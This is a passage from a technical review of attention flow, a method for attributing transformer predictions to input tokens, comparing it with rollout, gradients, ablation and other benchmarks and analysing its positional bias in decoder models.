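| 2 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| 3 | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.70 | −0.06 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| 4 | −0.09 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

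In the last layer, flow and rollout agree with blank-out scores about equally well, and both do far better than raw attention. On agreement with gradients, flow leads rollout by 0.07 and raw attention by 0.15. Abnar and Zuidema conclude that flow is more reliable than rollout, but in the last layer only the gradient comparison supports this.

The correlations also vary widely between sentences. In the last layer, the standard deviations for correlations with blank-out are 0.39 for raw attention, 0.24 for rollout and 0.22 for flow. For correlations with gradients, they are 0.35, 0.31 and 0.28. A sentence one standard deviation below flow's average has a correlation of 0.48 with blank-out and 0.33 with gradients. With 2,000 sentences, flow's lead of 0.07 over rollout is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small compared with the variation between sentences and comes from a single trained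 model.

### How much comes from the first layer?

The classifying position's raw weights in the first layer have a correlation of 0.69 with blank-out, compared with 0.70 for flow through all six layers. The correlations with gradients are 0.53 and 0.61. Flow's large advantage is therefore over raw attention in the upper layers. Plotting the first layer's weights would have given nearly the same agreement without a solver, but only if one knew to choose that layer, because the second layer's raw weights have a correlation of only 0.10 with blank-out.

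It is odd, then, that flow from the first layer scores just 0.32. In that layer, flow differs from raw attention only by the residual connection, which halves every weight and adds 0.5 to the classification token's weight on itself. Halving doesn't change the order of the tokens, so the whole drop from 0.69 to 0.32 must come from the classification token moving to the top of the ranking. One misplaced token can cause a drop this large in a short sentence. With 15 tokens, moving the least important one to the top of an otherwise perfect ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to about 0.63.

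The residual connection raises one token's flow score relative to the others, but this advantage shrinks in higher layers as the other tokens' scores rise. Some of flow's improvement with depth may therefore come from the shrinking advantage rather than from tracing attention through more layers.

Flow also stops improving early, at layer 3 on blank-out and layer 4 on gradients. This may be because first-layer attention puts an upper limit on each token's score, though the experiment didn't test this. If three or four layers provide enough routes for most tokens to reach that limit, further layers can't change their scores. Flow from the top of the model would then show little more than how much attention each token receives in the first layer. Ranking the tokens by those first-layer totals would be an easy check. If that ranking also reached about 0.70, the maximum-flow computation would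 be adding almost nothing.

### A larger model gives almost no signal

Abnar and Zuidema repeated the gradient comparison on 100 sentences with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. The model had been further trained on SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences labelled as positive or negative. In the last layer, the correlations were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow, each with a standard deviation of about 0.2.

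These results barely separate the methods. With 100 sentences and that much variation, each average has a standard error of about 0.02, so noise could easily explain the gap between rollout and flow, and may even explain the gap between flow and raw attention. More importantly, all three rankings are nearly unrelated to the gradients. The strong agreement in the first experiment may depend on the task, where one noun usually determines the answer, or on the small model trained specifically for it.

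The other evidence in the 2020 work comes from individual sentences. In one, BERT has to fill in the missing pronoun in "Mary convinced John of [blank] love", and only flow's scores for the two names are consistent with BERT's choice. In another, the number-prediction model gets the answer wrong, and both flow and rollout give a high score to a plural noun that isn't the verb's subject. Making that noun singular reverses the prediction, so the high scores do seem to mark the cause of the error. Chefer and colleagues objected that Abnar and Zuidema had compared their methods only with raw attention and had not used any benchmark that sets token importance independently of the network.

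### Are gradients and blank-out sound yardsticks?

A low correlation counts against flow only to the extent that the measure flow is compared with is accurate. Blank-out measures a real change in the model's output, but it removes one token at a time, so it misses redundancy. If a review calls a film both "wonderful" and "superb", the model may stay just as confident when only one of the words is removed, and blank-out will then give both a score near zero. The Shapley value handles this case better because it also counts what a word contributes when the other is absent. Blank-out also puts an unknown-word symbol in the sentence, which may make it unlike anything the model saw in training, so some of the change in the output may be caused by the symbol itself.

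Gradients don't require altering the sentence, but they describe only what happens very close to the original input. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) argue in *XAI for Transformers* that this makes gradients unreliable for transformers in particular. They analyze gradient × input, a common variant that multiplies the gradient by the token's vector. Ideally, the scores add up to the model's output, so each token gets a share of it. They prove that attention heads and layer normalization break this property.

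Normalization divides a vector by its own spread, so making the vector 1% longer leaves the result almost unchanged. Gradient × input measures the effect of that kind of change, so its scores nearly cancel when they pass through the normalization step, even when the model depends heavily on the vector.

Rank correlation gives the order of unimportant tokens as much weight as the order of important ones. If two methods agree on the order of the top five of ten tokens but put the bottom five in opposite orders, their Spearman correlation is 0.76, although most users would consider the two explanations identical. Some of the disagreement in these experiments may be about words like "the" and "to".

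### The emoji that reversed a prediction

Flow and ablation can also give different tokens the highest score. Metzger and colleagues gave three short sentences to a tweet sentiment classifier based on RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT.

| Sentence | Negative | Neutral | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| John is a killer. | 0.955 | 0.042 | 0.003 |
| John is a good killer. | 0.895 | 0.097 | 0.008 |
| John is a good killer 😊 | 0.098 | 0.317 | 0.585 |

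Adding the emoji (and dropping the full stop) raises the probability of "positive" from under 1% to 59%. Yet, excluding the special tokens that the model adds, "killer" has the highest flow score in all three sentences, and the emoji has a low score in the third. A user who looked only at the flow scores would conclude that the model had based a positive prediction mainly on "killer".

The case doesn't quite prove that flow's ranking is wrong, because Metzger and colleagues don't report what happens when one removes "killer" from the third sentence, which might change the output even more. But it does show that flow can't distinguish a word that supports the prediction from one that counts against it, whatever its scores are compared against. This is because a flow score is never negative and doesn't depend on which answer one wants to explain. *AtMan* (2023), which proposes an ablation method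 for large models, makes the same criticism of rollout.

Metzger and colleagues did find the emoji when they built a separate network for each head, and its flow was 1.0 in some heads. The information was in the attention weights, but averaging RoBERTa's 12 heads per layer hid it. However, finding the right head is much easier when one already knows that the emoji changed the prediction.

### Masking tests by other researchers

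Ali and colleagues also ran one of the few independent evaluations that include attention flow itself. In the first test, they started with a sentence of only unknown-word symbols and restored the original tokens one by one, from the highest ranked to the lowest. The probability of the correct answer rises quickly if the ranking is good, so a larger area under the probability curve is better. In the second test, they removed the lowest-ranked tokens first and measured the resulting error in the model's output, so a smaller error is better. They ran both tests on SST-2 and on BACE, a dataset of molecules whose atoms are treated as tokens.

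| Ranking method | SST-2: restoring (higher is better) | SST-2: removing (lower is better) | BACE: restoring | BACE: removing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.664 | 3.97 | 0.624 | 1.95 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.712 | 2.56 | 0.620 | 1.99 |
| Attention flow | 0.711 | 2.52 | 0.637 | 1.87 |
| Rollout | 0.713 | 2.43 | 0.653 | 1.77 |
| Gradient × input | 0.847 | 2.10 | 0.646 | 2.06 |
| Ali and colleagues' method | 0.908 | 1.56 | 0.707 | 1.61 |

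On the film reviews, flow does about as well as the last-layer weights it was meant to improve on. When restoring tokens, flow beats a random order by 0.047, while the best method beats a random order by 0.244. Rollout is slightly ahead of flow in all four columns. The results on the molecules are less clear, since gradient × input does worse than a random order in the removal test.

Ali and colleagues were testing a method of their own, and the restoration test favours methods that take into account which answer they are explaining, which flow doesn't. Neither point explains why flow failed to beat last-layer attention, which also ignores the answer. But Ali and colleagues tested flow on only two datasets, compared with nine for the other methods, because of the computation it needs. A 2025 masking benchmark by Azarkhalili and Libbrecht is larger, but it scored the single-run variant.

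### Agreement with other explanation methods

*A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022) examined how well attention-based scores agree with five established explanation methods. These were LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's answers on altered copies of the input; integrated gradients; DeepLIFT, which compares the network's internal activity with its activity on a blank input; and Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, which approximate Shapley values. The main results use rollout, but an appendix reports the same comparison for flow, on DistilBERT with 500 examples from each of four datasets. The figures first appeared in a workshop version, *Order in the Court* (2021).

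Kendall's τ measures agreement as the share of token pairs that two methods order the same way minus the share they order differently. For flow, the average τ ranges from 0.02 to 0.24. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.24 means that two methods agree on 62% of pairs, compared with 50% expected for two random orders. Averaged over the five methods, flow's agreement is 0.12 on the film reviews in SST-2, compared with 0.10 for rollout. Rollout is ahead on the other three datasets, with 0.22 against flow's 0.16 and 0.17 against 0.13 on two collections of sentence pairs that test logical inference, and 0.14 against 0.12 on pairs of questions from the website Quora.

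The established methods also disagree with each other, which makes attention flow's disagreement with them less damaging. On SST-2, Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP have a τ of 0.04, although both approximate the same quantity. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT have a τ of 0.05 on DistilBERT but 0.87 on a recurrent network, an older kind of model, given the same sentences. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) finds similar conflicts on tabular data and suggests that they may grow as models become more complex.

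Neely and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop using rank correlation to judge attention-based explanations, because it shows only whether two rankings are similar, not whether either is correct. This objection applies to both flow's good results in 2020 and its poor results here. It is weaker for blank-out, which directly measures the effect of removing a token. Even then, a high correlation shows only that flow predicts that effect, not that it explains how the model reached its output.

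### Human reading times

Brandl, Eberle and colleagues (2022), in *Do Transformer Models Show Similar Attention Patterns to Task-Specific Human Gaze?*, instead compared flow with human reading, using eye-tracking data from 12 native English speakers. The participants read 400 sentences from film reviews to judge their sentiment and 407 sentences from Wikipedia to identify relations between the things mentioned. The human score for each word was the average total time participants spent looking at it.

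| Score | Film reviews | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, last-layer attention | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| BERT, flow from the first layer | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| BERT, flow from the last layer | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Word rarity | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| E-Z Reader, a model of human eye movements | 0.65 | 0.51 |

These are Spearman correlations with reading time. The gap between the first and third rows is large, but flow from the first layer does as well as flow from the last. A first-layer score is just an edge's capacity, so it needs no maximum-flow computation. The benefit therefore seems to come from using the first layer's attention, much as in the number-prediction experiment, although Brandl and colleagues conclude that it is important to use flow rather than raw attention.

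Training BERT further on either task left flow's correlations almost unchanged. On the film reviews, a simple measure of word rarity did slightly better than flow, so a method can match human reading times without using any information about the model.

Brandl and colleagues also checked whether the words that people look at are the ones the model relies on. They added words to an empty input in order of importance and recorded the trained BERT's confidence in the correct answer. Adding the rarest words first did worse than adding words at random, even though rarity predicts reading time well, so agreement with readers is poor evidence that flow has identified what BERT relies on. Scores from two small networks trained only for these tasks worked better than any of the flow scores. Brandl and colleagues connect this with how widely flow spreads its scores. On the film reviews, BERT's flow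 scores were about as spread out as an even split over 12 words, while a uniform score would correspond to 17.

### Dropped negations in translation

In *Revisiting Negation in Neural Machine Translation*, Tang, Rönchen and colleagues (2021) tested whether flow could help find the reason translation models sometimes leave out a "not". In one example, a Chinese phrase meaning "unfortunately" came out in English as "fortunately". To see whether the negation had failed to reach the part of the model that writes the translation, they computed the flow between that part and the negation word in the source sentence. They took the highest flow from any position for each word, and compared negations that the model translated correctly with ones it dropped.

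The average flow was between 0.70 and 0.91 in every group. In English-to-Chinese translation, dropped negations had slightly more flow than correctly translated ones in all three layers tested (0.78 against 0.77 in the last). The correlation between a word's flow and whether the model translated it was never stronger than 0.15 in either direction. For raw attention weights, the correlation reached 0.23 from Chinese to English, which is still too weak to detect errors.

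The flow scores don't establish Tang and colleagues' conclusion that most of the information about the negation reached the translating part and that the error must therefore arise later. A flow score is only an upper limit, so 0.78 doesn't mean that 78% of the information arrived. Taking the highest score over many positions raises the figure further. The negation may have arrived and had no effect, or it may have been lost on the way without the flow score showing it.

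## Does it work on models that generate text?

One can compute attention flow for a model that generates text, but the scores favour tokens near the start of the input, whatever those tokens are. The published correction does not remove this bias, and many language models make it worse by giving the first token a very large share of their attention.

Most of the evidence so far comes from encoders, which process a whole text at once. Most current language models are decoders, which generate one token at a time and add each new token to their input. Abnar and Zuidema built their number-prediction model from the same blocks as GPT-2 but left out the restriction on attention that decoders use. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht wrote their 2025 software for encoders only.

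### What causal masking changes

A decoder learns to predict each token of a text from the tokens before it, so causal masking lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. In the attention graph, this removes every edge from a position to a later one in the layer below. For ten tokens, 55 edges remain between consecutive layers instead of 100. The first position keeps only the edge to itself, with a weight of 1.

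Metzger and colleagues built a flow network for this graph, in which flow runs from an input token to a single position in the last layer. To explain the prediction of token n, they choose position n − 1, because the model predicts token n from the final vector at that position. They run the solver once for each earlier token, whether it was in the user's prompt or generated by the model.

Metzger and colleagues also built a network for encoder-decoder models, which are common in translation. An encoder processes the source sentence without a mask, and a decoder generates the translation with a mask. Each decoder layer also has cross-attention, through which its positions attend to the encoder's final vectors, so the network has edges from the encoder's last column to every layer of the decoder. Flow from a source word goes up through the encoder and can enter the decoder at any layer. To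 score a word that the decoder has already generated, they use the decoder's network alone.

### Why earlier tokens score higher

Suppose every edge has the same capacity c, the model has at least two layers, and it is about to predict token n. Token m has edges to position m and every later position in the next layer. Only the edges to positions m through n − 1 are useful, because flow can never return to an earlier position. There are n − m of these edges, so the token's score can't exceed (n − m)c.

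The flow always reaches this limit. Each of the n − m positions can receive c from the token, pass it straight up through the layers, and send it to position n − 1 in the last layer. These routes share no edges, so together they carry (n − m)c. So when the model predicts the tenth token, the first token scores 9c and the ninth scores c, even though every attention weight is the same.

Equal capacities can't arise from causal attention, because the weights that each position gives must sum to one. The first position gives 1 to itself, while the tenth gives 0.1 to each of ten positions if it treats them equally. But the bias remains when every position spreads its attention evenly over the positions available to it. Without residual connections, position n − 1 gives 1/(n − 1) to each of these positions, and every edge on the routes below has at least that capacity. The same argument then gives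 token m a score of (n − m)/(n − 1).

This agrees with Abnar and Zuidema, who warn in their conclusion that both flow and rollout will favour initial tokens in a decoder. Rollout can be proportionally more biased than flow. With nine tokens, two layers, evenly spread attention and no residual connections, rollout gives the first token 0.31 and the ninth 0.01, while flow gives them 1.00 and 0.11.

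An input token's score depends on the edges that leave it, and earlier tokens have more of these, so the bias favours earlier tokens. Metzger and colleagues describe the opposite bias, towards tokens that the model predicted later, because these have more incoming edges. Their description does fit the other end of the flow, where later predictions use a position with more incoming edges, so every token's score tends to rise as the text grows. That makes scores hard to compare between predictions, but it doesn't favour later tokens within one prediction.

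Source words in an encoder-decoder model don't have this problem. If every edge has capacity c and the source sentence has M words, each word has M edges into the next column. Each edge can carry c up through the encoder and across to the final decoder position, so every source word scores Mc, whichever word the decoder generates next.

### The correction from 2022

Metzger and colleagues wanted scores with "positional independence", which means that if every edge has capacity c, every token should score c. Their formula divides the flow from token m by

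1 + (O − (n − m)) − m,

where O is the number of tokens in the whole sequence. The two m's cancel, which leaves 1 + O − n. Every token's score for a given prediction is then divided by the same number, so neither the ranking nor the ratio between any two tokens changes.

The formula also increases the difference between a token's scores for different predictions. In a ten-token sequence with equal capacities, the first token scores 4c for the fifth prediction and 9c for the tenth. The formula divides these scores by 6 and 1, giving corrected scores of 0.67c and 9c.

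The formula may be a misprint, since dividing by n − m would give every token exactly c. But dividing by n − m works only if the model has no residual connections. The table shows the scores of three tokens when a 12-layer model predicts the tenth token and every position spreads its attention evenly.

| Score | Token 1 | Token 5 | Token 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow without residual connections | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.11 |
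| The same, divided by n − m | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Flow with residual connections | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| The same, divided by n − m | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.56 |

With residual connections, the division overcorrects because the residual path gives the ninth token at least 0.5, no matter how few positions can attend to it. The ninth token then scores five times as high as the first.

Abnar and Zuidema recommend normalizing by the receptive field, meaning the positions that a given position can attend to, but give no formula. One could multiply each position's weights by the number of positions it can attend to. Evenly spread attention would then give every edge a capacity of 1, as in the equal-capacity case, so the scores would still need correcting. It would be safer to divide each score by the score a token in the same position would get if attention were spread evenly, in a network with the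 same number of layers and the same residual connections. This would need a second set of maximum-flow runs, but one could reuse the results for other texts of the same length.

### What the examples show

Metzger and colleagues tested their networks on individual examples and did not compare the scores with ablation. In one of the more convincing examples, they trained an encoder-decoder model to find values that make a logical formula true. The formula "b or (a and not a)" is true whenever b is true, and the value of a makes no difference. The tokens in the brackets had much less flow than b, even when the two halves of the formula were swapped. Word order therefore does not explain the result, though the example covers only one formula.

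A translation example is harder to judge. The model translated "The pilot lost her suitcase" into German with "Der Pilot", a male pilot. In networks built from single heads, one head had high flow from "pilot lost her" and "Der Pilot", while another focused on the pilot and the suitcase. Metzger and colleagues suggest investigating the first head to find the source of the error. They didn't test whether disabling that head would change the translation.

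Their main decoder example is the GPT-2 prompt they also timed, "My name is John, my profession is". The flow shifted heavily towards "profession" when the model predicted "doctor". This is sensible, but positional bias alone would produce some of the shift. With equal capacities, the flow from "profession", the seventh token, rises from a quarter of the first token's flow at the first prediction (2c against 8c) to just over half at the sixth (7c against 13c). This rise is gradual, so it wouldn't explain a sudden jump at one word.

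In GPT-2, the first token generally had the most flow. Metzger and colleagues found the same in DialoGPT, a version of GPT-2 trained further on conversations from Reddit. In one DialoGPT example, the first word, "The", had more than twice the flow of any other token. Metzger and colleagues suggest that attending heavily to the first token may be useful on Reddit, where many posts are very short. They caution that the result shows a bias in how attention is distributed, not necessarily in how the model behaves.

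Position alone can't explain such a large gap, because with evenly spread attention the second token should score almost as much as the first. A ratio above two also suggests that this network omits the residual connections. With those connections, the final position's own token scores at least 0.5 and no token can score more than 1, so the ratio can't exceed two.

### Attention sinks

Later research provides a better explanation than Reddit. Many language models give a large share of their attention to the first token regardless of its meaning, a pattern that Xiao and colleagues named the attention sink. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites a model with 15 billion parameters in which the first token received 46.7% of the attention on average and 83% in one layer. *Why don't Graph Transformers attend to the same token?* (Bismuth,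 2026) cites a similar finding for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, where a marker at the start of the text received more than 0.8 of the attention on average in nearly 80% of the heads.

*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) measured the sink in GPT-2 on 300 inputs of 40 tokens each, taken from film reviews, mathematics problems and computer code. In layers 4 to 11, positions in the second half of the text gave the first position an average weight of 0.563. Removing the information that identified the first token's word left the average at 0.561, but replacing its position signal with that of the second position reduced the average to 0.017. The sink in GPT-2 therefore depends on the first token's position and hardly at all on its word.

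One common explanation for attention sinks is that a head's weights must sum to one even if no earlier token is useful to it. The first token is a convenient place for the spare weight. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out that every later position can attend to it and that it takes in nothing from other tokens. Sinks may also help a deep model by slowing the mixing of information between tokens.

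A sink at the first position limits how high other tokens can score. The mask leaves that position with only one edge, down to itself, so any capacity that goes to it, in any layer, can carry flow only to or from the first token. If the final position gives a weight s to the first position in the top layer, no other token can score more than 1 − s without residual connections, or 1 − s/2 with them.

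Suppose s is 0.56 for every later position in every layer. Without residual connections, two layers are enough for the first token to score 1.0, while every other token scores at most 0.44. That gap is more than two to one, like the one in DialoGPT. With residual connections, the other tokens can score up to 0.72. These figures only illustrate the effect, since Ran-Milo and colleagues note that GPT-2's sinks are weaker in the first three layers and the last.

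The first token already scores 1.0 when attention is evenly spread, so the sink can't raise its score. The sink lowers the other tokens' scores instead, which may be reasonable, because a head that puts most of its weight on the sink takes in little from other tokens. But the first token's own score is misleading. A user who saw 1.0 for "My" in the GPT-2 example might think the word strongly influenced "doctor", although almost any other first word would probably have scored about the same.

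It is less clear that the sink itself has no effect. Bismuth describes sinks in language models as having almost no effect, and found a similar result in networks that predict properties of molecules. Removing all attention to the most-attended atom usually increased the error about as much as removing attention to a random atom, at least in networks that compute attention in the standard way. But *BOS Summary* (2026) cites a recent analysis arguing that the sink carries global information that affects the output. Xiao and colleagues also found that a model generating a long text fails if it discards the first few tokens from memory. The first position can therefore affect the output even when the word there does not, and a flow score can't distinguish the position's effect from the word's.

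One can leave the first token out when comparing scores. Under a causal mask, the other tokens' scores don't need to be recomputed, because deleting the first token and all the edges to its position would not change them. Leaving out the first token doesn't correct the positional bias among the remaining tokens, though.

Some newer designs have little or no sink. Bismuth cites work in which sinks disappeared when researchers removed the softmax normalization or added a gate that can reduce a head's output. Diffusion language models, which generate text by repeatedly revising all positions together, have sinks but no causal mask. According to *One Token Is Enough* (2026), their sinks can move between revisions and often fall on blank spaces or on placeholders for missing words. Without a mask, a sink position has edges to every token in the layer below, so flow from any of them can pass through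 it. The sink would therefore tend to make the flow scores more alike and would not reserve capacity for a single token.

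## What do attention weights leave out, and do other capacities do better?

An attention weight sets what proportion of a vector a head mixes in, but not the vector's length, its direction or what the rest of the layer does with the result. Attention flow leaves out these other factors because its capacities come from attention weights alone. In a 2025 benchmark, capacities based on gradients did better, but the improvement varied greatly between datasets.

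### What else a layer does

Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, write what a head adds to position i as

Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ W_V W_O.

Here xⱼ is the head's input vector at position j, and W_V turns it into a value vector. The output projection, W_O, turns the result back into a vector of the model's full size. The attention graph keeps only the attention weight wᵢⱼ.

A token with a smaller attention weight can contribute more to a head's output if its value vector is longer. If a head gives a weight of 0.6 to a value vector of length 1 and 0.2 to one of length 10, their contributions have lengths 0.6 and 2, so the second token contributes more than three times as much. Norm-based analysis, which Kobayashi and colleagues introduced in 2020, therefore measures the length of the weighted vector instead of the weight alone. *LIG* (Suzuki, Hino and Murata, 2026) reports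 that this work showed a head's output depends on both the weight and the vector's length. This could also be one reason some attention sinks have little effect, since a large weight on a very short vector adds almost nothing to the output.

The output projection can stretch or shrink what a head has collected, so it helps to determine how much each head matters. Averaging the heads, as attention flow does, gives each of BERT's 12 heads the same say. Suzuki and colleagues instead estimate a token's contribution within a layer as

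Σₕ (the token's share of head h's output) × (head h's share of the layer's output).

Averaging attention amounts to using the attention weight as the first factor and 1/12 as the second. Their estimates also involve a choice, the baseline input against which they measure each share. When they compared the product with a direct measurement for the whole layer, the agreement depended mainly on the baseline for the attention step.

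The feed-forward network has no edges in the attention graph because it doesn't move information between positions. It can still change how much a token matters. One of its units might respond only when a vector contains information from both "not" and "cute", in which case neither word has a separate share of the response. Chen and colleagues describe the network as a lookup, in which the incoming vector selects from a set of stored vectors. These are learned parameters, so part of what the layer adds doesn't come from any input token, and attention flow can't represent that part.

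Contributions can also have opposite signs. If a head gives an attention weight of 0.5 to each of two tokens whose value vectors are exact opposites, it adds nothing, but both edges have the same capacity as if the vectors reinforced each other. Chen and colleagues give negative credit to a value that pushes against the prediction, whereas flow scores can't be negative.

A token can also matter by changing where a head attends. For example, GPT-2 completes "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to" with "Alice". Some heads detect that "Bob" occurs twice, and others use this to alter the queries of later heads, which copy "Alice" to the output. Attention flow treats the resulting weights as fixed, so it can't distinguish a token that redirects attention from one that supplies the answer. Chen and colleagues follow queries, keys and values separately for this reason.

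Including the values and the feed-forward network isn't enough to show what caused a prediction. In the same work, removing the task from the prompt sharply reduced the credit of the heads known to perform it, but components in the first layer received high credit either way.

### How strong is the residual path?

Abnar and Zuidema derive the even split between attention and the residual connection without using W_V and W_O. This treats the vector that attention adds as about as large as the vector the position already holds, but in a real layer their lengths can differ greatly. If the position holds a vector of length 10 and attention adds one of length 2, a split by length would give the residual connection 0.83 and attention 0.17. The right split could also vary between layers and positions, but the even split is applied everywhere.

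Gradient measurements by Brunner and colleagues suggest that a weight of one half for the residual path can also be too high. After BERT's first layer, a position's own token typically had less than a third of the influence, whereas the even split guarantees it at least half. But gradients measure sensitivity, and small influences from many tokens add up, so this share doesn't directly estimate the strength of the residual path.

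### Does information behave like a conserved flow?

In a flow network, capacity that one path uses is unavailable to other paths. In a transformer, every later component can read the vector at a position without using it up, because reading multiplies the vector by a matrix and leaves the original unchanged. Ten positions can attend to the same vector without reducing what any of them receives.

Suppose there are no residual connections, and ten final positions all give their full attention to one position in the layer below. Each receives that position's whole value vector. But in a flow network that joins all ten to one terminal, they receive only one unit in total, because the weights leaving the shared position sum to one. If each attended to a different position, they could receive up to ten units.

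The objection is weaker for per-token flow from a single upper position. Information theory shows that with one sender and one receiver, copying can't get more information through a network than the minimum cut allows. If attention weights did limit how much information each edge could carry, the flow score would still be a valid upper limit on how much gets through.

Attention weights don't limit how much information passes between positions the way capacities limit flow. Multiplying a vector by 0.01 makes it shorter without removing any information, at least until rounding errors matter, and a later layer can make it longer again. In experiments by Brunner and colleagues, a linear map could usually identify a position's own token from its vector in BERT's last layer, even though that token had only a small share of the influence on the vector.

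A transformer layer can also cancel or overwrite part of the information it receives, but in a flow network, everything that enters an inner node must leave it. When information is lost this way, the network has room for flow that the model doesn't use.

Abnar and Zuidema warn readers to interpret their scores cautiously because the approximation involves many simplifying assumptions. They used only attention weights so that the method would work with any task or architecture that uses self-attention. To improve the method, they suggest using the "effective attention" of Brunner and colleagues, which removes the part of the attention pattern that can't affect the layer's output, or adjusting the attention weights with gradients.

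### Capacities from gradients

Generalized Attention Flow, by Azarkhalili and Libbrecht, follows the second suggestion. It builds the same kind of layered network but offers three choices of capacity. In the formulas, A contains the attention weights of one layer, and ∇A contains the derivative of the model's output y with respect to each weight. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying matching entries.

| Variant | Capacities |
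|---|---|
| AF (plain flow) | mean over heads of A |
| GF | mean over heads of max(∇A, 0) |
| AGF | mean over heads of max(A ⊙ ∇A, 0) |

The derivative estimates how much the output would rise if a head gave slightly more weight to an edge and kept its other weights the same. Since the head's output at position i is uᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼvⱼ, the chain rule gives

∂y/∂wᵢⱼ = gᵢ · vⱼ,

where gᵢ is the derivative of y with respect to uᵢ. This brings in the length and direction of the value vector. The output projection and all later feed-forward networks also enter, because gᵢ depends on everything between the head and the output. AGF multiplies the derivative by the weight, which gives gᵢ · (wᵢⱼvⱼ), an estimate of the effect of the vector that the head actually moved.

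These capacities therefore address several of the omissions, but only to the extent that the effects of small changes predict the effects of large ones. Unlike attention weights, they also depend on which answer is being explained.

Gradient-based capacities don't fully solve the problem of signs. Suppose an edge has weights of 0.8 and 0.2 in two heads, with derivatives of −1 and 2. The products are −0.8 and 0.4, so on balance the edge counts against the prediction. AGF sets the negative product to zero before averaging, which gives the edge a capacity of 0.2. Plain flow would give it 0.5, and GF would give it 1. *PR-XAI* (Azarkhalili, Li and Libbrecht, 2026) criticizes two earlier gradient methods for discarding negative gradients, but its own method also discards them.

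Combining gradients with maximum flow can also count the effect of the upper layers twice. The derivative for an edge in a lower layer already reflects how all the layers above use it, but the flow must still pass through those layers, where a low-capacity edge can limit it again. The rows of the new matrices also no longer sum to one, so if the gradients in one layer are generally small, that layer can become the bottleneck for every token.

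Azarkhalili and Libbrecht's formulas don't give the residual connection a capacity of its own. However, in their small example with made-up numbers, every position gives more than half its weight to itself. The usual adjustment for the residual connection, ½W + ½I, would produce that pattern, so their software may include it. They also use a barrier method to make the flow unique.

### The 2025 masking benchmark

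Azarkhalili and Libbrecht tested the three variants on five collections of texts: film reviews from SST-2 and IMDB, business reviews from Yelp, product reviews from Amazon, and news articles from AG News. They tested on 1,821 texts from SST-2 and 5,000 from each of the others, using a separately trained BERT model for each collection.

For each text, they ranked the tokens by score, masked the top 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%, and measured how far the probability of the originally predicted class fell. The AOPC score is the average drop over all texts and masking levels. A higher AOPC means that the prediction depended more on the tokens the method ranked highest.

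| Dataset | Raw attention | Rollout | AF | GF | AGF | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.348 | 0.322 | 0.371 | 0.412 | 0.427 | 0.405 (AttCAT) |
| IMDB | 0.329 | 0.354 | 0.313 | 0.491 | 0.498 | 0.371 (AttCAT) |
| Yelp | 0.383 | 0.260 | 0.398 | 0.396 | 0.429 | 0.443 (PartialLRP) |
| Amazon | 0.353 | 0.304 | 0.388 | 0.421 | 0.439 | 0.434 (integrated gradients) |
| AG News | 0.301 | 0.249 | 0.352 | 0.366 | 0.398 | 0.396 (DecompX) |

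AttCAT combines attention weights with the token vectors and their gradients. PartialLRP passes relevance scores back from the output, and DecompX splits each vector into parts that belong to different tokens.

Plain flow beats rollout on every dataset except IMDB. Raw attention also beats rollout on those four datasets, so rollout is a weak baseline here. Plain flow leads raw attention on the four by 0.015 to 0.051. These results are for single-run flow, not the original per-token method.

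AGF improves on plain flow on all five datasets, and the two methods differ only in their use of gradients. The average scores are 0.298 for rollout, 0.364 for plain flow and 0.438 for AGF. Half of AGF's average gain over plain flow comes from IMDB, where it scores 0.185 higher. On Yelp, Amazon and AG News, plain flow's gain over rollout is larger than AGF's gain over plain flow.

On SST-2 and IMDB, most of AGF's gain over plain flow doesn't require attention weights. GF, which uses only gradients, achieves 0.041 of the 0.056 gain on SST-2 and 0.178 of the 0.185 on IMDB. On AG News it achieves less than a third of the gain, and on Yelp it does slightly worse than plain flow.

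AGF doesn't lead on Yelp, where PartialLRP scores 0.443 and AttCAT 0.431. In the significance test, the value must be below 0.5 for AGF to count as better than the best rival. It is 0.813 on Yelp and below 0.1 on the other four datasets. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht suggest that slang and typing errors in the Yelp reviews caused this, but they don't test the explanation, and the rival methods were evaluated on the same reviews.

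Gradients also help less consistently when the measure is the model's accuracy after masking, where lower is better. AGF reduces accuracy to 0.52 on SST-2 and 0.47 on IMDB, compared with 0.72 and 0.68 for plain flow. On Amazon the gap is smaller, at 0.67 against 0.71, and on Yelp and AG News plain flow is better by 0.01.

AOPC, like the restoration test by Ali and colleagues, favours methods that use the predicted class. AGF uses it and plain flow doesn't, so some of AGF's lead may come from that rather than from a better account of how information moves.

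### Masking the least important tokens

The reverse test masks the lowest-ranked tokens first, so a smaller drop is better. AGF has the best AOPC on four datasets, with drops between 0.014 and 0.092. On Yelp, AttCAT does better than AGF, with a drop of 0.103 compared to 0.121.

The result for plain flow on Amazon is almost certainly a copying error. Its listed AOPC of 0.388 and log-odds score of −1.923 are identical to the values from the test that masks the highest-ranked tokens. Every other method has an AOPC between 0.092 and 0.174 on that dataset. Both numbers appear in the February 2025 preprint and in the version published at the ACL conference that July.

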